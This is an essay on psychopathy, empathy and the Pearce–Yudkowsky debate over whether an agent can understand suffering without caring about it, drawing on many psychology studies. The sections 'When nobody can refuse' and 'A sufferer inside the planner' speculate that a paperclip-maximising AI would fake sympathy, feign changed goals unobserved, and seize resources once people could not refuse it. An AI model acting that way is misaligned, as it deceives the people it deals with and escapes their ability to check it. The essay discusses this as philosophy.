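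A study of prisoners found the opposite result in the ultimatum game. Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010), in *Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, gave male inmates 19 offers to split ten dollars. Twelve of the men scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, and the researchers divided them by anxiety level. The six with low anxiety, a group many researchers regard as the truest psychopaths, were the most likely to refuse. They accepted 17% of the two-dollar offers and 10% of the one-dollar offers, while the inmates as a whole accepted more than half of each. Twelve of the 22 non-psychopathic inmates accepted every offer, as a player who cared only about money would, but none of the six low-anxiety psychopaths did.

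Their decisions resembled those of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Koenigs told UW–Madison's news service that psychopaths in prison are "quick to anger". If he is right, these men lack guilt and sympathy but still feel the anger that makes people turn down money. Six prisoners and twelve students are too few to establish how psychopaths generally behave, but the two studies make it unsafe to assume that a person without empathy will act out of calm, calculating self-interest.

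### The sensible knave

None of this would worry someone who cheated only when it was safe. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy but takes advantage of the exceptions. Karl would be a sensible knave if he could tell which buyers would see through him. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an argument to satisfy a man who felt no reluctance to cheat. He replied only that knaves tend to go too far and get caught, and that they give up their peace of mind for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The second reply doesn't apply to Karl, because cheating doesn't disturb his peace of mind.

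David Gauthier tried to give the knave a better answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared a straightforward maximiser, who breaks an agreement whenever he would gain by it, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps agreements with people he expects to keep theirs. Gauthier assumed that others can guess better than chance which kind a person is. If they guess well enough, they will offer the constrained maximiser deals that they would never offer a knave, and he will end up better off. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser and then to keep one's word even when one would gain by breaking it.

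Many critics reject the last step. Someone may benefit from being the kind of person who keeps promises even if it isn't rational to keep every one. A knave would also do best if other people mistakenly took him for a constrained maximiser.

Gauthier's constrained maximiser does not have to care about anyone, but the economist Robert Frank thought that caring was what made people trustworthy. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), he argued that emotions such as guilt and love are commitment devices, because they make people keep promises that a purely selfish person would break. Mealey uses this idea to argue that such emotions evolved because people who can show that they will cooperate attract partners.

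Suppose Anna and Karl's employer wants to open an office in another town, where he can't check the accounts and whoever runs it could steal without being caught. If he knows them both well, he will send Anna, because she would feel wretched about stealing from him. The guilt that keeps her from stealing also gets her the job. Karl can't convincingly promise not to steal, because the employer knows that nothing would stop him. So it was wrong to say that Karl can do everything Anna can do.

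Frank's argument depends on people being able to recognise real concern. He and two colleagues let students talk for half an hour, then asked them to predict whether their partners would cheat them in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. More than half of the players they expected to cheat did so, compared with about a quarter of all players. The students did better than chance but were far from reliable. Mealey expected an arms race, in which people become better at spotting cheats and cheats become better at hiding.

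Frank and Gauthier argue that a selfish person has a reason to be trustworthy to anyone who might refuse to deal with him. Jane has no such reason to spare the cow, because it can't refuse to deal with her. Gauthier accepted this and wrote that animals fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

### Offices and prisons

If Karl's way of life were an advantage, people like him should do well at work. *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* cites an estimate that psychopathy is three times as common in business as in the general population. It also mentions a researcher's remark that someone hiring a car salesman or choosing a politician might look for traits such as charm, deceitfulness and freedom from guilt. But the same article reports only weak support for the stereotype of the corporate psychopath, and being hired for these traits doesn't show that someone does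 the job well.

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, pooled the research on psychopathy and leadership. People with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but slightly less effective in the role and clearly less likely to lead by inspiring and supporting their staff. Men tended to gain from such traits, while women tended to be penalised for them. Because the average effects were small, Landay and her colleagues thought the alarm about psychopathic bosses might be overblown.

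Two other studies followed people's results over several years. Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues (2018) rated hedge fund managers' personalities from videos and found that those who seemed more psychopathic earned lower returns for their investors. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities and looked at their careers about fourteen years later. The selfish, combative and manipulative ones had gained no more power than anyone else, because being forceful had helped them about as much as being ungenerous had held them back.

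Most people in this research are only somewhat callous. Ene and colleagues cite estimates that psychopaths, who are at the top of the scale, make up 20–30% of prisoners but 1–3% of the population. This comparison exaggerates how much their callousness harms them, because the PCL-R counts crimes towards the score. The best evidence for shminux's view would be psychopaths who are rich and have never been caught, but they are hard to find. So some individuals may gain from lacking empathy, but the research gives little sign that most do.

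### When nobody can refuse

Almost all of Karl's difficulties come from other people's power to detect him and turn him away. Let r be what he gets when a buyer sees through him, which was 1 in the original example. His average is 5 − (5 − r)q. If he could force detected buyers to give him at least 3, he would never do better by being honest, even if everyone saw through him. If he could force them to give him the full 5, detection would make no difference. He would also get 5 every time if he could fake concern so well that q was zero.

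Koenigs and colleagues saw something like this on a small scale when they had prison inmates split money with another prisoner. When the other prisoner could refuse the split, the six low-anxiety psychopaths offered him 52% of the money on average. In a second game he had to accept whatever they gave him, and they offered 25%. Sixteen of the 22 non-psychopathic inmates still offered half in the second game.

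A superintelligent machine might be in the second situation with everyone. Clip, the agent that wants only paperclips, would deal honestly with a steel supplier who could recognise a cheat and sell to somebody else. If Clip became able to take the steel, it would keep paying only if paying led to more paperclips. It might keep paying for a long time, perhaps because it needed skilled steelworkers or because other machines could punish it. But people would then be safe only while they were useful or had protectors.

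Frank's argument also depends on feelings being hard to fake. Anna's blush is evidence of her feelings because she can't blush at will, but a machine could express sympathy whenever that served its goal. The argument would apply to a machine if people could examine its goals directly and refuse to work with it unless it cared about them. Clip might then have a reason to make itself really care, if that was the only way to get steel. It would also have a reason to make the change temporary, if no one would notice.

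## Whether suffering can be fully understood without being moved by it

To fake sympathy well, Clip would have to know when people cry out, what comforts them and what they would give to make a pain stop. Pearce thinks it could know all this and still not understand pain, because anyone who understood pain would be disturbed by it. In a comment in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?*, he says that being disturbing is part of what agony is, so a mind that found agony neutral would not have understood it.

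He compares Clip to someone building a perpetual motion machine, who would stop if he really grasped the second law of thermodynamics. But the builder would stop because he wants a machine that works, and the law means that he can't have one. Nothing about agony means that Clip can't have paperclips, so Pearce needs another reason why understanding agony would make Clip stop. He would have one if three things were true:

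1. A mind can't know what agony is like without feeling it.
2. A mind that feels agony wants it to stop.
3. A mind that knows in this way what someone else's agony is like wants that person's agony to stop.

### The bat and the colour scientist

Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) supports the idea that a mind can learn some things only by experiencing them. Nagel wrote that he could imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in his mouth, but this would tell him only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Studying the bat's brain would not help much either, because knowing the bat's experience requires something like its point of view, and observing its brain does not.

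The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the idea a sharper form in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, and argued as follows:

1. Mary has learned every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people's brains when they see it.
2. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
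3. So she did not know everything before, although she knew all the physical facts.
4. So the physical facts are not all the facts.

Philosophers who reject the conclusion usually accept that seeing the tomato changes Mary. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that she gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red, much as someone who has read every book about cycling gains an ability when he learns to ride. Others say that she comes to know an old fact in a new way, like a child who knows that a glass contains water and later learns to think of the water as H₂O. Jackson eventually gave up his conclusion.

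Suppose that the woman described earlier, who has never been able to feel pain but has studied it closely, becomes the world's leading expert on it. I'll call her Nora. Some people do have this condition, and according to *When Pain Isn't Painful* in The Philosophers' Magazine, the evidence suggests that they feel no pain at all, rather than pain they don't mind. If a new treatment let Nora feel toothache, she would probably say that she had never known what pain was like.

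If Jackson's original argument is right, Nora has learned a fact that an unfeeling Clip doesn't know, which is what Pearce's argument requires. If she has gained only an ability, Clip lacks that ability but knows all the facts. If she has come to know an old fact in a new way, Clip already knows that fact in scientific terms. So Pearce can accuse Clip of missing a fact only on the most disputed account of what Nora learns.

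Even on that account, learning what toothache is like doesn't settle what Nora will now want for other people. She may also have cared about their toothaches before. In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) studied twelve people born unable to feel pain. These participants tended to underestimate the pain of injuries when they could not see or hear how the injured person reacted, but they judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did. Those who were generally more emotionally empathetic saw more pain in the faces. The participants had presumably known grief and fear, so the study doesn't show that a mind that had never suffered in any way could judge pain from faces as well.

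### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied to Pearce in the LessWrong thread that Clip could know everything there is to know about pain and pleasure without having either. His argument, put in terms of pain, runs roughly as follows:

1. To know something about the world is to rule out some of the ways the world might have been. To model a thing well is to be able to predict it efficiently.
2. Clip can break a human mind into parts and model each of them, including the part that makes a person want an experience to stop. The person can't see how that part works, so the experience just seems awful to him.
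3. Clip can therefore predict when he will scream, what he will pay for relief and even what he will write about how impossible pain is to describe.
4. Nothing about pain will surprise Clip later, so it has nothing left to discover.
5. Someone may still say that Clip doesn't know what pain is, because it isn't moved. But then no human could know what it is like to be a conscious creature that loves paperclips without being compelled to make them.

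The last step is a symmetry argument. Most people would say they could understand such a creature perfectly well and go on using staples. If they can, then understanding what moves someone else does not generally require being moved by it, and Pearce has to explain why suffering should be an exception.

Pearce argues that love of paperclips would not be a basic feeling in the way that agony is. He imagines a man whom experimenters have trained, with electrodes in his pleasure centres, to adore paperclips. If they cut the connections between those centres and his thoughts about paperclips, he would stop caring about paperclips and realise that they had never been valuable in themselves. Agony, however, is bad for whoever feels it, whether or not it is linked to an outside object.

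This is a plausible account of the man with the electrodes. But it suggests that we can understand him without wanting paperclips ourselves, as long as we know what pleasure is like and that he gets it from paperclips. If so, Pearce has allowed that a person can understand what somebody else wants without coming to want it. He also doubts that a feeling for paperclips separate from pleasure and pain could exist. If it did, he says, humans would be partly ignorant too, and could fix this by adding something to their brains. He admits to "floundering" over how a mind with both kinds of feeling would choose between them.

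The weaker part of Yudkowsky's argument is the step from successful prediction to complete knowledge. Before she left her room, Mary could have predicted everything that people say about red, including what she would say herself when she saw the tomato. If she still learned something when she saw it, then an agent can predict everyone's behaviour and still have something to learn. Clip might likewise work out which injuries make an animal cry out without knowing what pain feels like. In the thread, a commenter called whowhowho similarly suggested that "understand" should not be limited to modelling and predicting.

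Yudkowsky thinks this extra knowledge seems necessary only because people can't see how their own feelings work. They imagine Clip as a mind without the feelings they call happiness or pain, and conclude that it must be missing some knowledge. He may be right, but he has not proved it, and philosophers still disagree about Mary. He can explain how Clip could be dangerous without proving this, because anything Clip could learn only by feeling pain would not improve its predictions.

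### A sufferer inside the planner

Another commenter, Kawoomba, thought Clip might end up containing pain regardless of its goals. To predict a tortured man almost perfectly, Clip might have to run a program that worked the same way as the man's mind. If the man's pain comes from how his mind works, the program would be in pain too. Part of Clip would then be suffering, just as we say a person is in pain when only part of his brain produces the pain.

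Someone objected that a good prediction doesn't always require a copy. Goodstein sequences, for example, are calculations that can start from any whole number, often grow enormous and always end at zero. A program that skips the calculation and prints zero gives the same answer. In the same way, Clip might predict a scream without running anything that resembles a man in pain. But this is easier for a single scream than for everything a man might say and do over a week. Clip would also have no reason of its own to avoid running programs that suffer.

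Kawoomba pointed out that even if Clip did simulate a man in pain, the pain would exist without guiding Clip's actions. Another commenter added that the simulated man could change what Clip does only if he had some access to its planning or to the controls of its machines. Without that access, he would no more change Clip's course than painting "suffering is wrong" on a thrown rock would change the rock's.

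Shminux thought that a sensible designer would deliberately separate Clip's model of a human from its goal, so that nothing in the model could disturb the goal. Pearce could reply that Clip then doesn't understand the human's pain, just as a landlord doesn't feel his tenant's toothache. That is a reasonable use of "understand", but the landlord can still know exactly when the toothache will affect what the tenant does. Shminux accepted that a walled-off simulation is not really a first-person perspective, and said that this would be a feature of a sound design.

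### Pain that people don't mind

People may not always be moved even by their own pain. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition usually caused by brain damage, people seem to feel pain but not mind it. The philosopher Nikola Grahek drew attention to the condition in his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, patients can tell where and when they feel a pain, but show no distress and do not try to avoid it.

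The most careful clinical study, by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues, found only six patients who met strict criteria. The researchers pricked and pinched them, squeezed their calves and Achilles tendons, and threatened them with punches and with needles to the eyes. The patients hardly flinched, and some laughed. In a test with electric currents, three of them first called the current painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, but the range between painful and intolerable was more than seven times as wide for the patients.

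Grahek concluded that these patients have real pain without its painfulness. Griffith and Kind (2023) object in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* that the patients' words don't support him. One woman said a pinprick hurt but she didn't know what it was, then touched her chest and wondered if it was her heart. Two patients in another study repeatedly denied that a pin hurt, even when it drew blood. Many of the patients also had brain damage that affected their understanding of language, so their answers to questions about pain are hard to interpret.

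Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, agree that the cases are rare and the reports ambiguous, but think Griffith and Kind dismiss them too quickly. Some patients without language problems say they are in pain, and someone whose pains have changed completely might well be unsure what to call them. Duval and Klein also mention that patients who have just had morphine often say the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. These reports are much more common, though they come from heavily drugged people.

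If Griffith and Kind are right to doubt that asymbolics feel pain, the condition is no evidence about whether pain must move the person who has it. If Grahek is right, it shows that a person can have the sensation of pain without wanting it to stop. Pearce can accept this, since he was talking about agony. He can say that asymbolics no longer suffer because the sensation is no longer awful for them.

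Colin Klein's account is the most awkward for Pearce. In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their own bodies. This would explain why they also ignore threats, and it places the fault in how they relate to their pain, not in the pain itself. If their pain is still as unpleasant as anyone else's, they feel something awful and are not moved by it, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish that the pain is still as unpleasant. According to an abstract for a talk at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference (AAP, 2026), none of the main kinds of theory fully accounts for asymbolia.

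Pearce's remarks about pleasure raise a similar difficulty for him. When Yudkowsky suggested that happiness seems desirable because of how it motivates us, Pearce answered that drugs can produce bliss without desire. If pleasure can occur without wanting, perhaps agony can occur without wanting it to stop. Pearce would need to explain why agony is tied to motivation if bliss is not, and asymbolia doesn't settle whether agony has that tie.

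### Feeling somebody else's pain

Severe pain almost always brings a strong wish to end it, at least in ordinary people. Pearce's argument also requires that people who feel *another person's* pain want to end that person's pain. His favourite example was mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people feel what they see happening to others. He wrote that such people "can't run slaughterhouses or death camps".

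Pearce offered no study of how people with mirror-touch synesthesia behave. Psychologists' studies of them are small and have conflicting results. Banissy and Ward (2007), in *Mirror-touch synesthesia is linked with empathy*, found that ten people with the condition reported stronger emotional reactions to others than people without it did, but scored no higher on a measure of cognitive empathy. Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2016) found no heightened empathy in a larger group. The best evidence that the condition makes people kinder comes from Ioumpa and colleagues (2019), who had 18 people with this or a similar condition and 20 others divide money between themselves and someone else. The first group gave more away. This fits Pearce's view, but it doesn't show that people with the condition are unable to harm anyone.

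Evidence from temporary pain supports him better. Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011), in *What Constitutes Torture?*, asked volunteers to judge the use of cold in interrogating prisoners. Those who had an arm in ice water at the time thought the practice more painful and less acceptable than those who had an arm in room-temperature water. So people seem to underestimate suffering they are not feeling, and to oppose inflicting it more when they feel some of it themselves.

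But volunteers who had taken their arm out of the ice water ten minutes earlier judged the practice much as if they had never felt the cold. They had just learned what it was like, and presumably still knew. Being in pain seems to have affected people's judgment more than knowing what the pain was like. This suggests that Pearce's ideal mind would have to keep feeling other creatures' pain to stay moved by it, because remembering the pain would not be enough.

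### Turning away

A mind that goes on feeling other creatures' pain might simply try to stop feeling it. Batson, who ran the study of Sheri and the waiting list, spent much of his career distinguishing this wish from concern for the sufferer. In one experiment he and his colleagues reported in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), 48 female students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks. Elaine was an actress, and the shocks were fake. Some students knew they could leave after watching two of the ten rounds, while others expected to watch them all. Each then had the chance to take Elaine's place.

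The researchers had also given every student a harmless pill. They told some students that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so that they would attribute any tenderness they felt to the pill and see their reaction to Elaine as mainly distress. They told the others that it would make them feel uneasy, so that they would see their reaction as mainly concern for her.

| How the students saw their reaction | Offered to take Elaine's place if they could leave | Offered if they had to stay and watch |
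|---|---|---|
| Mainly distress | 33% | 75% |
| Mainly concern | 83% | 58% |

The distressed students usually helped when helping was the only way to stop watching, but usually didn't when they could walk away. The others mostly helped even when they could leave. The experiment supports the distinction between affective empathy and concern, though each group had only twelve students and psychologists still argue about whether people who help out of concern are really trying to make themselves feel better.

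### Enjoying it

Sadists don't want to get away from others' suffering. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Buckels, Jones and Paulhus gave students a choice of unpleasant jobs, including cleaning toilets and dropping live bugs into a coffee grinder. The grinder made a crunching noise, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. About a quarter of the students chose to kill the bugs, and on average they scored highest on a questionnaire about enjoying cruelty. In a second experiment, students with high scores were willing to do a dull task for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise.

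In eight studies with over 2,000 participants, reported in *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019), people who were more sadistic got more pleasure from hurting someone, but this depended on their believing that the person had suffered. That doesn't fit well with Pearce's claim that people who enjoy another's pain have misrepresented it, though the claim may be true of some of them. If the sadistic participants had mistaken the victim's pain for something pleasant, believing that he was suffering should not have made hurting him more enjoyable.

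Some sadists probably enjoy a victim's panic because they know how dreadful it is. No experiment has tested what a sadist would do if he felt the pain as his victim feels it. He might stop, or he might find another victim whose pain he didn't have to share.

### What a planner would need to understand

If understanding suffering means predicting what it makes people say and do, Pearce's claim is false. Clip could have this understanding and use it against people. If it means knowing what suffering is like, his claim is probably still false, because someone can remember being in agony, recognise that another person is in the same state and do nothing to help. A bully who was beaten as a boy, for example, may know very well how his victim feels.

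Pearce's claim becomes much more plausible if understanding means feeling the other's agony now, with all its awfulness, in the part of the mind that makes decisions. Such a mind would have a powerful motive to end the feeling. But it might do so by turning away, like Batson's students, or put up with the feeling to get something it wanted more. A mind that understands suffering has to want the sufferer to be better off only if "understanding" also includes concern, and then the claim is true by definition.

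A planner that had to deal with people would need to predict them, but it would not obviously need anything else. Humans often predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which can make them share some of the feeling, and this method might be efficient for a machine too. But a surgeon can learn how much an operation will hurt from earlier patients' reports, and she works better if she doesn't feel the pain herself. A planner that felt the agony of everyone it thought about would also have trouble thinking about anything else. Its designers, or the planner itself if it could change its own design, would therefore have a practical reason to remove the pain while preserving its ability to predict people.

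## What psychopaths understand about other people

Shminux believed psychopaths already resemble such a planner, because they predict other people well without sharing their pain. Pearce believed psychopaths have missed something. Psychologists have tested psychopaths on several abilities relevant to this disagreement.

Suppose Dean, a prisoner with a high score on the PCL-R, watches Lee, a new arrival, walk towards a cell where two men are waiting to rob him. Dean might not realise that Lee doesn't know about the men. He might not see that Lee is frightened when Lee finds out. Or he might not know that robbing Lee is morally wrong, and not just against the prison's rules. If Dean understands all of this and still doesn't warn Lee, he fits shminux's description.

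### Reading minds

Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people think, want or feel "theory of mind", which is more or less the same as cognitive empathy. They test it by asking people to explain a character's remark in a story, spot a social blunder, or choose the word that best fits a photograph of someone's eyes.

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants. A negative correlation in the table means people with more psychopathic traits did worse on the tasks.

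| Studies included | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 studies | −0.126 | −0.168 to −0.083 |
| Prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions | −0.107 | −0.237 to 0.023 |
| The general community | −0.170 | −0.218 to −0.123 |
| Tests of thoughts and beliefs | −0.146 | −0.236 to −0.056 |
| Tests of feelings | −0.118 | −0.163 to −0.071 |

Psychopathic traits go with slightly worse mind reading. With a correlation of −0.126, about 54% of the more psychopathic half of a population would be in the worse half at mind reading, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That difference is far too small to explain why some people defraud or assault others. Part of the deficit may also come from lack of effort, since people who aren't interested in others may not try hard on a long test about them.

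The estimate for prisons and hospitals matters most for Dean. Its interval includes zero but also a larger deficit than the one in the community, so it doesn't show that psychopathic prisoners understand other people's minds normally. Small studies are a general problem in this field. Song and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 388 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and that the typical study had about a 22% chance. Two early British studies found no deficit, but one compared 25 psychopathic men with 25 others and the other compared 19 with 18, so they could easily have missed an effect of average size.

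The meta-analysis also provides little support for popular accounts of the psychopath as a gifted manipulator. The interpersonal and affective traits, which include conning and callousness, were associated with slightly worse performance than the impulsive and antisocial traits were. But a swindler may not need unusual insight if he is willing to try the same lie on many people.

Gillespie and Abu-Akel, who both worked on the meta-analysis, have since reported a result that contradicts it. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025), they showed 92 healthy adults a 15-minute film about four friends having dinner and asked 45 questions about what the characters thought and felt. People who scored higher on meanness, which covers callousness and lack of remorse, made fewer mistakes. In particular, they were less likely to read too much into the characters'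 behaviour. Perhaps callous people are less inclined to look for hidden feelings. But most participants were young women, and the average meanness score was 44 out of 57, which is surprisingly high for healthy volunteers. The result needs repeating, preferably with people whose callousness someone else has assessed.

Part of the inconsistency may come from treating psychopathy as one thing. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022), another meta-analysis, concludes that its traits relate differently to cognitive and affective empathy. In June 2026, PsyPost's *Researchers map the specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* described a new study in which callous traits went with not feeling others' emotions, while antisocial traits went with being worse at taking other people's perspective. That would support shminux's view, because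 the callous people would not be the ones who misunderstood. But it is hard to reconcile with Song and colleagues' finding about which traits go with worse mind reading.

A comparison with autism gives better evidence that poor mind reading doesn't produce callousness. *Dissecting empathy*, a study of 110 British adults, found that psychopathic traits went with a weaker emotional response to other people's feelings, whereas autistic traits went with difficulty working out what others were thinking. *Feeling, caring, knowing* compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys. When asked to imagine deliberately hurting someone to get something, the boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about both the victim's feelings and their own than the autistic boys did. If difficulty reading minds were enough to make a child indifferent, the autistic boys should have been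 indifferent too.

### Taking another person's viewpoint without being asked

Nearly all these tests prompt people to think about someone else's mind. Outside a test, nobody is going to ask Dean what Lee knows, so he has to wonder about it himself. Psychopaths might seldom ask themselves such questions, even if they can answer them when prompted.

Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, tested this in American prisons with a computer game called the dot task. A figure dressed as an inmate stands in a room with dots on its walls. Suppose two dots are on the wall in front of the figure and one is on the wall behind it. The player can see three dots, but the figure could see only two. If the game asks how many dots *the player* can see, the answer is three, and he can ignore the figure.

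Most people can't quite ignore the figure. They typically answer about 50 milliseconds more slowly when only two of the three dots are in front of it than when all three are. The delay suggests that they also count the dots the figure can see, without meaning to, and that this number competes with the right answer. Psychologists call the effect altercentric interference, meaning that someone else's viewpoint gets in the way of one's own. Players can also be asked how many dots the figure can see, and then their own view slows them down.

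The prisoners included 22 men who counted as psychopathic and 28 who clearly did not. The psychopathic men could take the figure's viewpoint when the game required it, and their own view interfered with their answers about as much as it did for the other men. But when they reported what they saw themselves, the figure's viewpoint did not interfere with their answers as it usually does. According to Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths' Disregard for Others is Not Automatic*, the men who showed the least interference from the figure's viewpoint tended to have more assault charges.

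*Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student's account of research on the task, notes that prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were faster at reporting their own view. In this game, the deficit therefore gave them Shminux's "cognitive advantage", though it saved them only a fraction of a second.

Drayton and colleagues concluded that psychopaths can think about other minds deliberately but are less inclined to do it automatically. Researchers disagree about whether the dot task measures this. The student's account mentions experiments in which an arrow produced a similar delay to a human figure. An arrow can't see, so people may be slower because their attention follows the direction in which something points. If so, psychopaths might be better at ignoring a distraction and no worse at considering other people. Later experiments suggest that people do work out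 what the figure can see in some versions of the task, depending on the design.

Ordinary people may not take someone else's viewpoint automatically. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* reports a version of the task in which people first answered only from their own viewpoint. At this stage, another viewpoint did not interfere with the answers of adults, schoolchildren or children who had recently gained their sight. If ordinary people take someone else's viewpoint only after the task has made them think about it, they may be less different from psychopaths than the original result suggested.

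Counting the dots that a cartoon prisoner can see is also very different from realising that a real prisoner is about to be robbed. The dot task makes it more plausible that Dean is able to work out what Lee knows but never thinks to, though it doesn't show that this is why he doesn't warn Lee.

### Noticing fear and sharing pain

James Blair, a psychologist who has studied psychopaths since the 1990s, thinks psychopathy starts with a weak reaction to other people's distress. Most children find it unpleasant to see someone frightened or crying, so they learn not to cause such distress. His theory is that a child who barely reacts to others' fear and sadness does not learn this. If he is right, psychopaths might find those two emotions especially hard to recognise.

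Meta-analyses disagree about whether psychopaths have particular trouble recognizing fear. In 2008 Marsh and Blair pooled 20 studies of antisocial people and found that these people had the most trouble recognizing fearful faces. But many antisocial people are not psychopathic. In 2012 Dawel and colleagues pooled studies of psychopathy itself and, as Song and colleagues report, found difficulty recognizing expressions in general, not just fear or sadness.

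A man who could not recognise fear in others might hurt people partly because he didn't realise he was frightening them. But if he had difficulty recognising emotions in general, that would suggest an ordinary cause, such as inattention or a poor vocabulary for feelings, rather than a faulty response to distress. It also wouldn't explain why he harms people instead of just misunderstanding them.

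Individual studies of offenders often find no difference. Domes, Hollerbach and colleagues (2013), in *Emotional Empathy and Psychopathy in Offenders*, tested 90 male offenders with low, medium or high PCL-R scores, and were surprised to find that empathy did not differ with the level of psychopathy. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* describes a systematic review of 66 studies that used Hare's checklists and reported 1,672 results. The reviewers could not usefully combine the results because the studies reported them in such different ways. They thought the assumption that psychopaths lack empathy had received too little scrutiny. Hedrih (2025), in *Violent offenders more likely to perceive ambiguous faces as angry, study shows*, described German research that found no sign of impaired fear processing in violent prisoners. The researchers had not selected these men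 for psychopathy, though, so we can learn little about Dean from this result.

Dean might recognise Lee's fear and feel nothing in response. To look for shared feeling, researchers have scanned people's brains while they watch others in pain. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men short films of one hand touching another, for example by stroking it, hitting it or pushing it away. The experiment had three parts:

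1. The men watched the films without any instruction to empathise.
2. They watched again, and the researchers told them to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling.
3. The researchers did similar things to the men's own hands, to find out which brain regions responded when a man experienced them himself.

In the first part, the brain regions that responded to a man's own experience were less active in the psychopathic offenders than in the other men. When the researchers told everyone to empathise, the difference became much smaller. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopaths respond less spontaneously to other people's experiences, but fairly normally when they try.

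Most earlier studies could not have revealed this. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that researchers usually record how people respond while passively looking at pictures, which does not show whether psychopaths could respond differently if asked to.

But a brain scan can't show that the offenders in Meffert's study felt another person's pain. The same regions may become active when someone imagines a movement or pays closer attention to a hand, and people can do either on request. In *Reply*, Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014) also discuss evidence that autistic people respond more normally when researchers tell them to empathise. If they do, this pattern isn't unique to callous people and can't by itself explain callousness.

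A larger study found that imagining another person's pain did not help psychopaths respond to it. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners while they looked at pictures of injuries. The brains of the 37 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R responded in the usual way when they imagined that the injury was their own, but not when they imagined it happening to someone else. In some of these men, imagining another person's pain went with more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward.

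The two studies differ in too many ways to say which is right. Meffert's offenders watched moving hands and were compared with men from outside. Decety's prisoners looked at still pictures and were compared with one another. "Feel what he feels" may also be an easier instruction to follow than "imagine that this is happening to him". If Decety and colleagues are right, Dean can vividly imagine how being robbed would feel to him, but this does not carry over when he thinks about Lee.

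*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reviews studies in which people with psychopathic traits judged feelings as well as others did, but showed different brain activity while doing so. They may work out the answer differently, as someone with no ear for music might learn from the score which passages are sad.

### Telling right from wrong

Dean may know that Lee will suffer and still not see that this makes it wrong to rob him. Blair tested this in 1995 with a method that psychologists had developed for children. A child hears about a pupil who hits a classmate and a pupil who talks in class without permission. The researcher then asks whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Even quite young children usually say that talking would be fine but hitting would still be wrong. They treat the rule against talking as a convention, which someone in authority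 can change, and the rule against hitting as a moral rule, which nobody can change.

Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other men in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths distinguished much less between moral and conventional rules, and when they explained why something was wrong, they were less likely to mention harm to the victim. This may not mean that they failed to understand morality. They said that breaking either kind of rule would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed it, so they were not treating hitting people as a mere breach of convention. They may have exaggerated their disapproval to the psychologist because they hoped to be released.

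In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove prisoners' incentive to condemn everything in order to look good. They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to say which. This time, a man's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did.

*Psychopaths and blame* argues that telling the men how many acts belonged in each category made the task easier. A clever prisoner could sort the acts by recalling which ones other people call immoral, without seeing for himself why they are wrong. Intelligence explained 54% of the differences in performance. The total psychopathy score did not predict performance, but men who scored higher on the affective traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, did worse. Those traits are the most relevant to Blair's theory. Aharoni and his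 colleagues therefore removed most of the support for Blair's finding, but did not show that callousness has no effect on moral understanding.

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record in the Netherlands judged 21 moral dilemmas. Seven of the dilemmas were impersonal, like flipping a switch that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The other 14 were personal, like pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more readily than the personal ones, with no significant difference between the groups.

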